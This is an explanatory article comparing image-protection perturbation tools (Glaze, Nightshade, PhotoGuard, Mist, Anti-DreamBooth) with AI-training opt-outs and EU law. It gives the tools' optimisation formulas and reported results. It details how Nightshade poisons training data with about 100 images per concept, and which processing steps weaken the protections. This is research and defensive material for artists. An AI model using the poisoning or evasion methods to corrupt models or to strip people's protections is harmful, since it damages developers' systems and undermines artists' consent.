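# Glaze and Nightshade compared with PhotoGuard, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and training opt-outs

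## What is each tool meant to prevent?

Glaze, Nightshade, PhotoGuard, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth are tools that make small changes to a digital image before its owner posts it online, to disrupt AI image generators that later take it in. Researchers published all five in 2023, the year after the release of Stable Diffusion, the first large text-to-image model of its type that anyone could download and modify. Opt-out schemes, such as those of the company Spawning, leave the image unchanged. The artist asks developers not to train on the work, and developers who respect the request exclude it.

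Glaze and Mist compete to some extent, but otherwise the five tools guard against different people doing different things to a picture, at different stages of a model's development and use. They are much easier to tell apart with some knowledge of how image generators work.

### Training, fine-tuning and editing

All five tools target latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. These models have an encoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers, a denoiser, which works on the compressed version, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into an image. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023), the PhotoGuard paper, describes how developers train the denoiser. They encode an image, gradually add random noise to the compressed version until only noise remains, and train the denoiser to predict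 the noise added at each step. To generate a new picture, the trained denoiser starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at every step by the user's text prompt, and the decoder turns the result into an image.

Developers train the base model, the general-purpose generator, on pictures and captions from the web. LAION, the best-known collection, holds about 5 billion images, and the first version of Stable Diffusion cost around $600,000 to train. After that, developers seldom start from scratch. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 each continued the training of an earlier version, so developers can still train an existing model on newly posted images.

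Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. Someone downloads a base model and trains it a little further on a small set of pictures. The *Glaze* paper (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that as few as 20 works by one artist are enough to copy that artist's style, in under 20 minutes on a low-end consumer graphics card. DreamBooth, a popular technique, does the same for a person or an object. It ties the subject to a rare made-up word such as "sks", so that the prompt "a photo of sks person" produces images of that person. Textual inversion, a lighter method, leaves the model's weights unchanged and only searches for a numerical representation of a new "word" that stands for the subject or style.

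Editing involves no training. The user gives a trained model one picture, the software encodes it and adds some noise, and the denoiser then removes the noise, guided by the prompt. Doing this to a whole picture is called image-to-image generation. The user can also keep part of the picture unchanged. For example, Salman and colleagues take a photo of two men watching a tennis match, keep the heads, and turn the rest into a wedding.

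### Perturbations and their budgets

Each tool makes a change to the pixels called a perturbation (the Glaze team calls it a cloak, and the PhotoGuard team calls it immunization). A program computes the perturbation for each image by testing which tiny changes cause the largest errors in a model. When Salman and colleagues used random noise of the same strength instead, the edits came out almost the same as they did without it.

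The perturbation budget limits how much the picture may change. An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. PhotoGuard's budget is 16/255, so no number may change by more than 16, and a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. Mist's budget is 17/255. A larger budget generally gives stronger protection but a worse-looking picture.

Glaze and Nightshade instead set their budgets with LPIPS, a score from a neural network that estimates how different two images look to a person. In their makers' experiments, the cap was 0.05 for Glaze and 0.07 for Nightshade. This cap puts no fixed limit on any single pixel, and there is no simple way to convert it into a number of pixel steps.

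### Who the adversary is

A threat model states who the adversary is, what they want and what they can do.

PhotoGuard, from MIT, is meant to make it harder for someone to edit another person's photo with an off-the-shelf model. The adversary finds the photo online and types in the change they want. Since they train nothing and use only that photo, no other photo needs protection. Salman and colleagues don't claim to prevent such editing altogether, because anyone with Photoshop and some skill can still fake the scene. They also concede that a perturbation computed against current models may fail against later ones, so they propose that developers offer immunization themselves and train future models to respond to it. Lasting protection would then depend on the developers' cooperation, as it does with an opt-out.

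Anti-DreamBooth (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023), from the company VinAI Research, is meant to stop someone from using DreamBooth to fine-tune a model on a few photos of a victim and then generating images of the victim in any scene, for fake news or harassment. This is a harder problem than PhotoGuard's because the model that the perturbation must spoil does not exist yet, and the adversary will create it by training on the protected photos themselves. In the easiest case the team considers, the defender knows which base model and training prompt the adversary will use. The team defended this assumption as realistic because Stable Diffusion was then the only high-quality open generator, which was fair in March 2023 but is much less so now.

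Anti-DreamBooth's stronger assumption is that every photo the adversary collects carries the perturbation. Le and colleagues tested weaker coverage using sets of four photos and a score for how closely the generated face matches the real one. The score was 0.63 with no photos protected, 0.61 with one, 0.53 with two and 0.33 with all four. The team calls the defence still effective when half the photos are protected, but on this score it has lost two-thirds of its effect. Someone with years of unprotected photos on social media is therefore poorly protected unless the platforms adopt the tool, as the team hopes they will.

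Glaze, from the University of Chicago, is meant to stop mimics from training a model to copy an artist's style. A mimic may be a hobbyist or a well-funded company. Shan and colleagues assume that the mimic has a good base model, plenty of computing power and samples of the artist's work, and also knows about Glaze and will try to get round it. In one earlier case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave the model away. A mimic's model can still draw castles or faces, but Glaze is meant to make them come out in a style other than the artist's.

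A mimic does not always need to fine-tune a model. The training data contains so much labelled work by the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski that typing his name into a base model is enough to imitate his style, and cloaking new pictures cannot undo what the model has already learned. The University of Chicago team writes on its website that Glaze is less effective, or not effective at all, for styles already in base models, such as Van Gogh's or impressionism. A mimic who does fine-tune can use pictures from before the artist started using Glaze. In the team's own test, most artists still judged the protection successful when only a quarter of the mimic's training pictures were cloaked. For established artists with a lot of older work, Shan and colleagues still rely on opt-out and removal options at the sites that host it.

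Mist is meant to prevent more kinds of copying than the other tools for art. It builds on AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, designed to protect paintings from textual inversion and image-to-image copying. Le and colleagues objected that AdvDM dealt only with the simpler case, in which the generator's weights stay fixed. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, set out to cover the case where the weights change as well. They argued that existing perturbations each worked against one method of copying but failed against others. PhotoGuard's, for instance, worked well against image-to-image generation but failed against textual inversion. They therefore combined AdvDM's approach with an attack on the encoder, so that a single perturbation would protect against DreamBooth, textual inversion and image-to-image generation. Like Glaze, Mist is meant to stop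 mimics who fine-tune a generator, but it is also meant to stop people who feed one painting into a generator and ask for a variation.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), also from Chicago, treats the artist as the attacker and the developer of a base model as the target. The technique is data poisoning. Artists post altered pictures, the developer's scraper collects them, and the trained model draws a cat when any user asks for a dog. The tool is meant to make scraping without permission expensive. The Nightshade team regards opt-out lists as unenforceable and easy to ignore, and offers the tool as a deterrent against developers who ignore them. Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, reports that Shawn Shan, the first author of both Chicago papers, confirmed that it affects only future training and does nothing about images developers have already scraped.

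Nightshade is also not designed to protect the image it is applied to or the artist's style. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page advises artists at risk of mimicry not to post images treated only with Nightshade. The university's *Nightshade Software User Guide* recommends running Nightshade first and Glaze second, though it says the two "step on each other's toes a bit". The guide also recommends against publicly labelling such images because developers would then filter them out, whereas an opt-out works only if developers notice it.

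The least settled part of Nightshade is how many poisoned images it needs. Each image poisons one concept, and the attack works best when everyone alters pictures of that concept, such as cars, in the same way. This is why TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* describes Nightshade as a weapon for groups of artists and Glaze as a defence for individuals. The commonly quoted figure of about 100 poisoned images per concept comes from experiments in which the team trained a small model on a million images or updated a large one with 100,000 new ones. In the small model, the number needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, and averaged about 2 percent of them. The large pretrained models had seen an average of 986,000 related images for each concept tested. If the same proportion held when training such a model from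 scratch, the attack would need nearly 20,000 poisoned images per concept. The paper does not include that experiment, so the figure of 100 is best read as applying to updates of modest size.

Opt-outs have the simplest threat model because they assume no adversary. They are meant for developers who would leave a work out if asked, and they don't stop a hobbyist who downloads 20 pictures and ignores opt-out registries.

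| Tool | What is protected | From whom | At which stage | How many images must carry the protection | Is the code open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | One photo | Anyone editing it with an existing generator | Editing | One, the photo itself | Yes |
| Anti-DreamBooth | A person's likeness | Someone who trains a model on that person's photos | Fine-tuning | All of them, by design | Yes |
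| Glaze | An artist's style | A mimic, whether hobbyist or company | Fine-tuning | As many as possible; the makers tested down to a quarter | No, free app |
| Mist | Paintings and their style | A mimic, or someone copying a single work | Fine-tuning, textual inversion and image-to-image | One against image-to-image copying; most or all against fine-tuning | Yes |
| Nightshade | No particular image; it deters scraping in general | Developers who train on work without permission | Training or updating the base model | About 100 per concept in the makers' tests, more for larger training sets | Free app under its own licence |
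| Opt-outs | Any work the request covers | Developers willing to comply | Collection of training data | None; a request must cover each work | Not applicable |

### Code and releases

The Glaze team offers its program for free but keeps the source code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The code for PhotoGuard, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth is on GitHub, and the Mist repository also includes AdvDM. Closed code probably slows an attacker down, but it only partly hides the method, because the Glaze paper describes the algorithm in some detail and anyone can run the program on their own pictures and study the output.

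The papers on Glaze, AdvDM and PhotoGuard appeared in February 2023, followed by Anti-DreamBooth in March, Mist in May and Nightshade in October. The Glaze app for Windows and Mac came out in March 2023, and artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June. That August the team added WebGlaze, a free, invitation-only web service for artists who work on phones and tablets or lack a suitable graphics card. The Nightshade app came out on 18 January 2024 and was downloaded 250,000 times in five days (*University of Chicago's AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days*, 2024).

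In November 2026 the University of Chicago's Glaze site offered version 2.2 for Windows, which supports newer Nvidia graphics cards. The Mac edition was still at 2.1 in June 2026, according to the package list of Homebrew, a software installer for Macs. In version 2.1, the team responded to a published attack. Nightshade has changed much less. In May 2026 its download page still listed version 1.0 for Windows and 1.0.2 for Mac, a bug fix from April 2024.

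## How does each tool change an image, and what did its makers report?

All five tools solve an optimisation problem of the same general form. Each starts from an image $x$ and searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises or maximises some quantity inside the model without exceeding the budget. The tools differ mainly in which quantity they use.

PhotoGuard, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth find their changes with projected gradient descent, a standard method for fooling image classifiers. At each step, the program works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would help, moves every value slightly in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. PhotoGuard takes 200 of these steps. Glaze and Nightshade take 500 steps with a different optimiser, and instead of trimming changes, they add a penalty whenever the LPIPS score exceeds its cap.

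### Moving the encoder's output towards a target

PhotoGuard comes in two versions. The simpler one, the encoder attack, solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \; \| E(x+\delta) - E(g) \|_2^2$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $g$ is a plain grey picture. The condition under "min" is the budget of 16 steps per pixel value. A person still sees the original photo, but the encoder turns it into numbers close to those for a grey rectangle, so the denoiser has little of the photo to work with. It still has the text prompt, though. When Salman and colleagues tried their wedding edit on the protected tennis photo, the model still drew two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

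The diffusion attack replaces the encoder with the whole editing process $f$, from the encoding to the finished picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \; \| f(x+\delta) - g \|_2^2$$

Now the edit itself should come out grey whatever the prompt. In the tennis example, the wedding suits disappeared. This version needs much more computation because the program has to trace each pixel's effect through every denoising step. Tracing every step took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so the team traced only a few.

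In February 2023 PhotoGuard's team reported results for 60 edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared edits of protected photos with edits of the same photos unprotected, using FID (Fréchet inception distance), which measures how much two sets of images differ. The FID was 83 for photos with random noise, 131 for the encoder attack and 168 for the diffusion attack. Only the increase over random noise counts as protection. Researchers usually compute FID from thousands of images, so 60 is very few, but the three ranked in the same order on the team's other similarity scores.

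The test was less demanding than a real forger's attempts would be. For each photo, the team searched for a random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) that gave a convincing edit of the original, then reused that seed on the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a forger whose first attempt fails can try more seeds. Salman and colleagues also warned that cropping, rotating or filtering a photo might disable the perturbation, and pointed to existing research on making perturbations more robust.

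Glaze also moves the encoder's output towards a target, but its makers chose the target much more carefully. The encoder has to keep enough information to rebuild the whole picture, including objects, positions and colours as well as style. A perturbation that shifts all of this at once spends most of its budget on things a mimic doesn't care about. Nobody has a formula for "style" that would let a program pick out the right part, so Glaze gets at it by comparison. It uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the artist's picture in another style, say Van Gogh's, with the same subject and layout. The two versions then differ mostly in style, and Glaze moves the original towards the repainted copy:

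$$\min_{\delta} \; \| E(x+\delta) - E(\Omega(x,T)) \|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\, 0)$$

Here $\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy repainted in style $T$, $p$ is the LPIPS cap of 0.05, and $\alpha$ scales the penalty for exceeding it. To choose $T$, the program measures each candidate style's distance from the artist's work, as the encoder represents them, and picks at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A style too close to the artist's own might make no visible difference to the imitations.

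Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest version. They fine-tuned models on the work of individual artists, then showed professional artists four originals beside four imitations and asked how successful the protection had been. The artists chose "successful" or "very successful" in 93.3 percent of cases with Glaze and 4.6 percent without it. When only a quarter of the training images were protected with Glaze, the figure was 87.2 percent.

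The artists also counted an imitation as a failure if it was simply a bad picture, so their ratings measure more than a change of style. This matters most in the tests of countermeasures. When the mimic added noise to the cloaked pictures or compressed them before training, Glaze's success rate stayed above 87 percent, partly because the imitations came out noisy or blurred. Cleaning up the finished imitations lowered it only to about 85 percent. The raters also weren't neutral, since they came from artists' own networks and most expected artists to lose work to AI. The team also ran an automatic check with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The artist's genre was missing from CLIP's top three guesses for 96 percent of imitations, against 2.4 percent without Glaze. Genre is a coarse measure of one artist's style, but the gap is very large. On its website, the Glaze team has since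 acknowledged two published attacks.

The budget of 0.05 also came from the artists. More than 92 percent were willing to post pictures with that much change, and almost a third would have accepted a change of 0.2, which is plainly visible.

### How Nightshade gets by with few images

Nightshade, from the same laboratory, uses nearly the same formula as Glaze:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \| E(x+\delta) - E(a) \|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\, 0)$$

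In Nightshade, the target $a$ is a picture of a different subject, and the cap $p$ is 0.07. To poison the word "dog", Nightshade collects photos whose captions are strongly associated with dogs. It uses an image generator to make many images from the prompt "a photo of a cat", then alters each dog photo so that its features move towards those of one of these images. A person still sees an ordinary dog photo with a normal caption, but a model trained on it learns from features close to a cat's, labelled "dog".

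Shan and colleagues first tried a cruder method, giving real cat pictures dog captions. That took 750 images to succeed 85 percent of the time on large pretrained models, and anyone who looked at the images would notice the mismatch. Nightshade reached the same rate with 100 poisoned images on SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model, and 96 percent with 200. A generated picture counted as a success if CLIP classified it as something other than what the prompt asked for, which happened less than 8 percent of the time with unpoisoned models. In one of the paper's examples, 50 poisoned images were enough to turn cars into cows.

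The team says 100 pictures can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions because any one concept takes up very little of the training set, a property they call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1 percent of captions, and more than 92 percent of the nouns the team examined each appear in less than 0.04 percent. The poisoned images only have to outweigh the clean images of the same concept and closely related ones.

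The relevant count is even smaller for SDXL, because the team only updated the finished model, using 100,000 new images (the paper's appendix gives 50,000). If dogs are about as common in those images as in LAION-Aesthetic, the update contained around 100 clean dog captions, so 100 poisoned images would roughly match that number.

Each of Nightshade's poisoned dog images also has more influence than a natural photo, because they all train the model towards the same generated cat. Ordinary dog photos vary in breed, pose, background and caption, so they change the model's weights in somewhat different directions and their effects partly cancel out.

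In tests on SDXL, the makers also found that poisoning "dog" spoiled "puppy" and "husky", so rewording the prompt did not avoid the damage. When they poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the model's overall quality fell below that of a generator from 2017, even on unrelated prompts. That took 25,000 poisoned images, a quarter as many as the clean images in the update. More worrying for developers, discarding the images with unusually high training error caught fewer than half of the poisoned ones and lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5 percent. It also threw out a tenth of the clean images.

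### Raising the denoiser's error

AdvDM, the method that Mist builds on, needs no target picture. Where training adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce its error, AdvDM holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,n} \, \| n - D_\theta(z_t, t) \|_2^2$$

Here $D_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$, and $z_t$ is the encoded picture with noise $n$ mixed in at level $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all noise levels and all random noise. No program can compute this average exactly, so AdvDM draws a new noise level and new noise at each of its 40 steps. The model treats the resulting picture as unlike anything it has learned to draw.

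Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM with textual inversion on photos of aeroplanes. It cut precision, roughly the share of generated images that could pass for members of the real set, from 0.659 to 0.037. They also tested an attack on the encoder alone, which pushed the encoded picture away from the original and cut precision to 0.023. They still preferred AdvDM because it distorted the shapes and colours of the aeroplanes, whereas the encoder attack mostly left noise in the background.

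Liang and Wu combined the two approaches in Mist, released in May 2023:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 17/255} \; w \, \mathbb{E}_{t,n} \, \| n - D_\theta(z_t, t) \|_2^2 \; - \; \| E(x+\delta) - E(y) \|_2$$

The first term is the same as AdvDM's. The second moves the encoder's output for the image towards its output for a target $y$, a picture densely covered with the word "MIST". The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term should help against DreamBooth, which changes the denoiser but normally leaves the encoder alone. A perturbation that relies on the denoiser's current weaknesses may stop working once the denoiser's weights change, but one aimed at the encoder should still work.

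Their DreamBooth results on Van Gogh's paintings fit this reasoning. Precision was 0.88 without protection, 0.38 with AdvDM's term alone, 0.26 with the encoder term alone and 0.10 with both. With textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, AdvDM's term alone gave 0.02, compared with 0.22 for the default combination. A weight one-tenth the default did better than the default in both tests (0.04 and 0.02), and they reported finding no consistent pattern. They generated only 50 images per test and labelled the paper as unfinished, so small differences between settings mean little.

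Liang and Wu also compared targets for the encoder term. At first, a blank black picture did about as well as the "MIST" pattern, with precision of 0.28 against 0.26. After the mimic cropped and resized the paintings, precision rose to 0.84 with the black picture but only to 0.58 with the pattern. This suggests a blank target like PhotoGuard's grey picture is a poor choice when the mimic fine-tunes a model, although PhotoGuard's makers designed the tool to protect against editing.

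Anti-DreamBooth raises the denoiser's error too, but for a denoiser that the adversary has yet to train:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta^*, x) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{DB}(\theta, x+\delta)$$

The right-hand side describes the adversary, who runs DreamBooth on the protected photos and ends up with weights $\theta^*$. The left-hand side describes the defender, who wants a model with those weights to reconstruct the original photos as badly as possible. Each side depends on the other, and solving the problem exactly would require a full fine-tuning run for every candidate perturbation.

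Le and colleagues approximated it with a stand-in model that they trained alongside the perturbation. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the current stand-in.
2. Train the copy briefly on clean photos of the person.
3. Adjust the perturbations to raise the copy's error.
4. Train the stand-in itself on the newly perturbed photos.

The stand-in is thus trained much as the adversary's model would be. The team also tried a simpler method, training one stand-in on clean photos and never updating it.

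They tested both methods in March 2023 on 50 people from each of two face datasets, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. The identity scores given earlier, 0.63 without protection and 0.33 with it, come from VGGFace2. On that dataset, the alternating method also raised the share of generated images with no detectable face from 7 to 63 percent. Its effect was weaker on CelebA-HQ, where the share rose from 10 to 31 percent and the identity score fell from 0.68 to 0.50. The team judged the alternating method better, but on these measures the fixed stand-in came close on VGGFace2 and was slightly ahead on CelebA-HQ. It also took two minutes to run instead of five. In a separate study, 40 people looked at sets of six generated images and counted the good ones. With protection, the average fell from 4.72 to 0.42.

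Adding a target picture, as Glaze and Mist do, made Anti-DreamBooth almost useless. On VGGFace2 the share of images without a detectable face stayed at 7 percent. The problem was specific to that design. *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (2023) used Anti-DreamBooth's alternating training in a new method, ACE, and reported the first targeted attack on diffusion models to beat untargeted ones.

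Anti-DreamBooth's own evaluation is weakest on ordinary image processing. After JPEG compression at quality 50, only 11 percent of generated images lacked a detectable face and the identity score rose back to 0.56, most of the way to the unprotected figures. Le and colleagues described this as a slight weakening because a general measure of image quality stayed poor. But compressing or blurring the training photos can itself degrade the generated images, and the comparison doesn't include unprotected photos processed the same way. Many websites compress the photos that users upload, so some of the protection could be lost before an adversary does anything.

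### What the makers said about rival tools

Each team compared its tool with others on its own task, using its own settings and measure, so the claims don't show how the tools rank.

Glaze's makers wrote that PhotoGuard cannot prevent mimicry because it is designed to suppress all the information in a picture. To test this, they adapted PhotoGuard and two anti-facial-recognition tools to protect art, giving them the same encoder and LPIPS budget as Glaze. Fawkes did best of the three, with a success rate of 41.0 percent, compared with 93 percent for Glaze. Fawkes used a random picture by another artist as its target, whereas Glaze uses a repainted copy of the same picture, so the gap is good evidence for the central idea behind Glaze. The test is less informative about PhotoGuard itself, because the team used only the encoder attack and pushed the encoded picture towards a string of zeros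 instead of the encoding of a grey picture.

Nightshade's makers found that their earlier tool, Glaze, works poorly when adapted to poison a base model. A successful attack with Glaze needed 800 images, about as many as the crude method that uses false captions. They also called Mist insufficient for this purpose, but gave a figure only for Glaze. Le and colleagues argued, without testing this, that Glaze's repainted targets would be hard to adapt to photos of people's faces.

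Liang and Wu made the boldest claim, that of Mist, Glaze and random noise, only Mist still worked after cropping and resizing. They cropped 64 pixels from every side of the protected paintings, resized them to the original dimensions and trained on the result. Their evidence was a handful of sample pictures, with Glaze at a budget of 20/255 and Mist at 17/255. Their own DreamBooth measurements are much less encouraging. With Mist's default settings, cropping and resizing raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72, not far below the 0.88 for unprotected paintings. FID still showed some protection, at 340 against 280 without Mist. They published neither score for Glaze, so the size of Mist's advantage after cropping, if it has one, is unknown.

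## How do opt-out lists and metadata tags differ from altering the image?

Artists can record an opt-out in a central registry, on their own website or inside an image file. The best-known registry belongs to Spawning, the start-up of Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, which also built two tools for websites.

### Spawning's registry and website tools

Have I Been Trained is a search site for LAION-5B, the picture collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Artists who find their work there can add it to Spawning's Do Not Train Registry. The search covers only pictures already in LAION-5B, but Spawning also lets website owners register a whole domain, including anything they publish on it later. For copies on other people's sites, such as Instagram reposts, artists can install a browser extension and register each picture they find. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* compares opt-out methods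 to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but cover most of the sandwich when stacked.

Spawning's opt-out registry works only if developers check it before they train, which they can do with Spawning's software package, *datadiligence*. LAION-5B is a list of links, so developers who use it still have to download the pictures. Checking the registry at that point also catches opt-outs that artists made after LAION compiled the list. The check doesn't affect pictures a developer already has or models already trained on them.

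By March 2023 Spawning's registry held 80 million opt-outs, under 2 percent of LAION-5B. According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), only about 40,000 came in one by one through the search site. The rest came through partnerships with platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock. Stability AI promised to respect the opt-outs when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. Spawning's *ai.txt* also lists Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, as a partner.

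The registry may not be working in 2026. An undated catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, lists an update from September 2025 but describes the public site as under maintenance.

Spawning's second tool, ai.txt, is a file that artists put on their own website to allow or refuse AI training, with separate settings for different types of media. Developers are supposed to read it when they download a picture, so it applies even if they found the link on someone else's site, but it doesn't cover copies hosted elsewhere. In the terms of its WordPress plugin for ai.txt, Spawning declines to guarantee enforcement. The files stay online whatever happens to the company, but they work only while developers' software reads them.

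Kudurru, launched in October 2023, needed no cooperation from developers. WinBuzzer's *Kudurru* (2023) describes a network of participating websites that detected scrapers in real time, then blocked them or sent them a different picture from the one they had requested. In July 2025, Dryhurst wrote that it "shut down global AI image training for 2 half-hour periods". This is probably an exaggeration, because the picture accompanying the quote in HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025) shows Kudurru stopping img2dataset, a popular program for downloading image datasets, and developers who already had their images could have carried on training. It is unclear whether Kudurru still runs.

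### Signals on websites and in image files

The most common opt-out, the robots.txt file, is much older than AI image generators. In it, a website's owner lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that should stay away from all or part of the site. AI companies' crawlers have their own names, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, so owners have to add each new one or refuse all crawlers and risk disappearing from search engines. Google and Apple each use one crawler for both search and AI training. To refuse only the training, owners have to list "Google-Extended" or "Applebot-Extended", names that exist just for this purpose.

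The art site DeviantArt proposed "noai" and "noimageai", tags in a web page's code that signal an opt-out from AI training. It also sends opt-outs in HTTP headers, the technical information that accompanies each download. The program img2dataset follows these headers by default, but its users can turn that off. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found the "noai" tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024.

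C2PA is a standard for metadata that records where an image came from, and it can also hold a training preference. This metadata is part of the file, so it can stay with the picture when someone copies it, but Spawning confirmed that X and Pinterest remove it from uploads. Artists also have to add it when they create the picture, or upload the picture again, so it suits new work better than old.

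Developers who want to comply with opt-outs have many signals to check. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counts at least ten independent mechanisms, which sometimes conflict.

In September 2026 ArtStation moved to make protection from AI training the default. The default may matter more than the choice of format, because few people change it. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million websites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains in October 2026. The opt-out appeared on 60 to 95 percent of sites where the platform set it by default, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners had to switch it on.

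The overall share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because Lawenda took the site lists from Common Crawl, a web archive that leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.3 percent of sites opted out, compared with 2.9 percent on the Common Crawl list.

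### Legal force in the European Union

In the EU, an opt-out can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including commercial AI developers, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The exception doesn't apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" when the work is online. A developer then needs permission or some other legal basis. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify these reservations and comply with them.

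The Court of Justice has yet to decide whether Article 4 covers AI training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November, advises the court on this question in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. He concluded that the exception generally covers training, as long as developers avoid obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten*. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but the court often follows such advice. If it does, an artist who never opts out will usually have no copyright claim in the EU against a developer who trains on lawfully accessible work.

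The law is less clear on which opt-outs count. Polish law requires a machine-readable format with metadata, while Slovak law prescribes no form. Lawenda also describes a 2024 Amsterdam court ruling that a robots.txt file was insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court, hearing a photographer's case against LAION, said it was disputed whether a notice in ordinary prose is machine-readable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule in that case on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The law is also unsettled on whether a platform's default counts as the artist's own decision, which could matter for ArtStation's users.

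The European Commission opened a consultation on opt-out protocols in December 2025 but had not published an approved list by October 2026. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) calls for a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026), written for a tech-industry policy site, warns that requiring ineffective mechanisms would make AI development harder and more expensive.

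### Can artists use these signals, and do crawlers obey them?

Liu and colleagues, who include Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao of the Glaze team, surveyed 203 artists. About 120 already used Glaze, but only 84 had heard of robots.txt. Almost all of them wanted some way to block AI crawlers. Of the 38 who had a personal website and knew about robots.txt, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, so Glaze users are probably overrepresented in the sample.

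Many artists couldn't have used robots.txt. The team checked 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of these, only the paid version of Wix let artists edit the file, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a switch for opting out of AI crawling, which 17 percent of its 293 artists had turned on. That is low for a group so worried about AI, but far above the 0.19 percent Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in the five European countries.

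Liu and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by setting up two websites that refused AI crawlers and recording visits for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but ignored it. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file, though it obeyed when the team prompted it to visit. The team also tested 23 crawlers that other companies run to fetch pages for ChatGPT apps, and 20 never requested the file. These crawlers matter less to artists worried about training, since they mostly collect pages to answer a user's question.

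Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found less encouraging results in 40 days of their university's web logs. Among 130 bots that identified themselves, compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. The file therefore seems to work fairly well against the largest companies' training crawlers but poorly against many others. Liu and colleagues recognised crawlers by their declared names and internet addresses, so they would have missed a scraper posing as an ordinary browser.

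Websites can also refuse to send pages to a crawler, as Kudurru did. In late 2024 the network company Cloudflare offered a one-click setting that blocked 17 AI crawlers by name, but only 5.7 percent of popular sites using Cloudflare had switched it on. Blocking doesn't help with Google or Apple, because a site must let their crawlers in to appear in search.

### What a perturbation can do that an opt-out cannot

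A perturbation doesn't rely on anyone's cooperation, so it can hinder even a mimic who ignores opt-outs. It also stays in the image when a website strips the metadata or someone reposts the picture, although compression can weaken the protection. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* argues that opt-outs work only on web domains the artist controls, and that software for recognising registered works misses modified copies. Spawning's browser extension and its automatic matching of exact duplicates solve only part of this problem.

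An opt-out leaves the picture exactly as the artist made it and can cover work that has been online for years. The artist can also change or renew an opt-out later, whereas a perturbation is fixed once someone has downloaded the picture. That person can then wait for a model or cleaning method that defeats it. Salman and colleagues point out that waiting was often enough to get around earlier tools that altered photos to keep models from learning from them.

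The Nightshade team tested whether the attack works across models by computing poisoned images with one model and using them to train another. With 200 poisoned images, the success rate was lower than when the two models were the same, but it stayed above 72 percent. This is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on knowing the exact model, though all the models tested dated from 2023 or earlier.

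The two approaches don't conflict, and artists can opt out of training while also posting altered pictures.

### Poisoning as a reason to respect opt-outs

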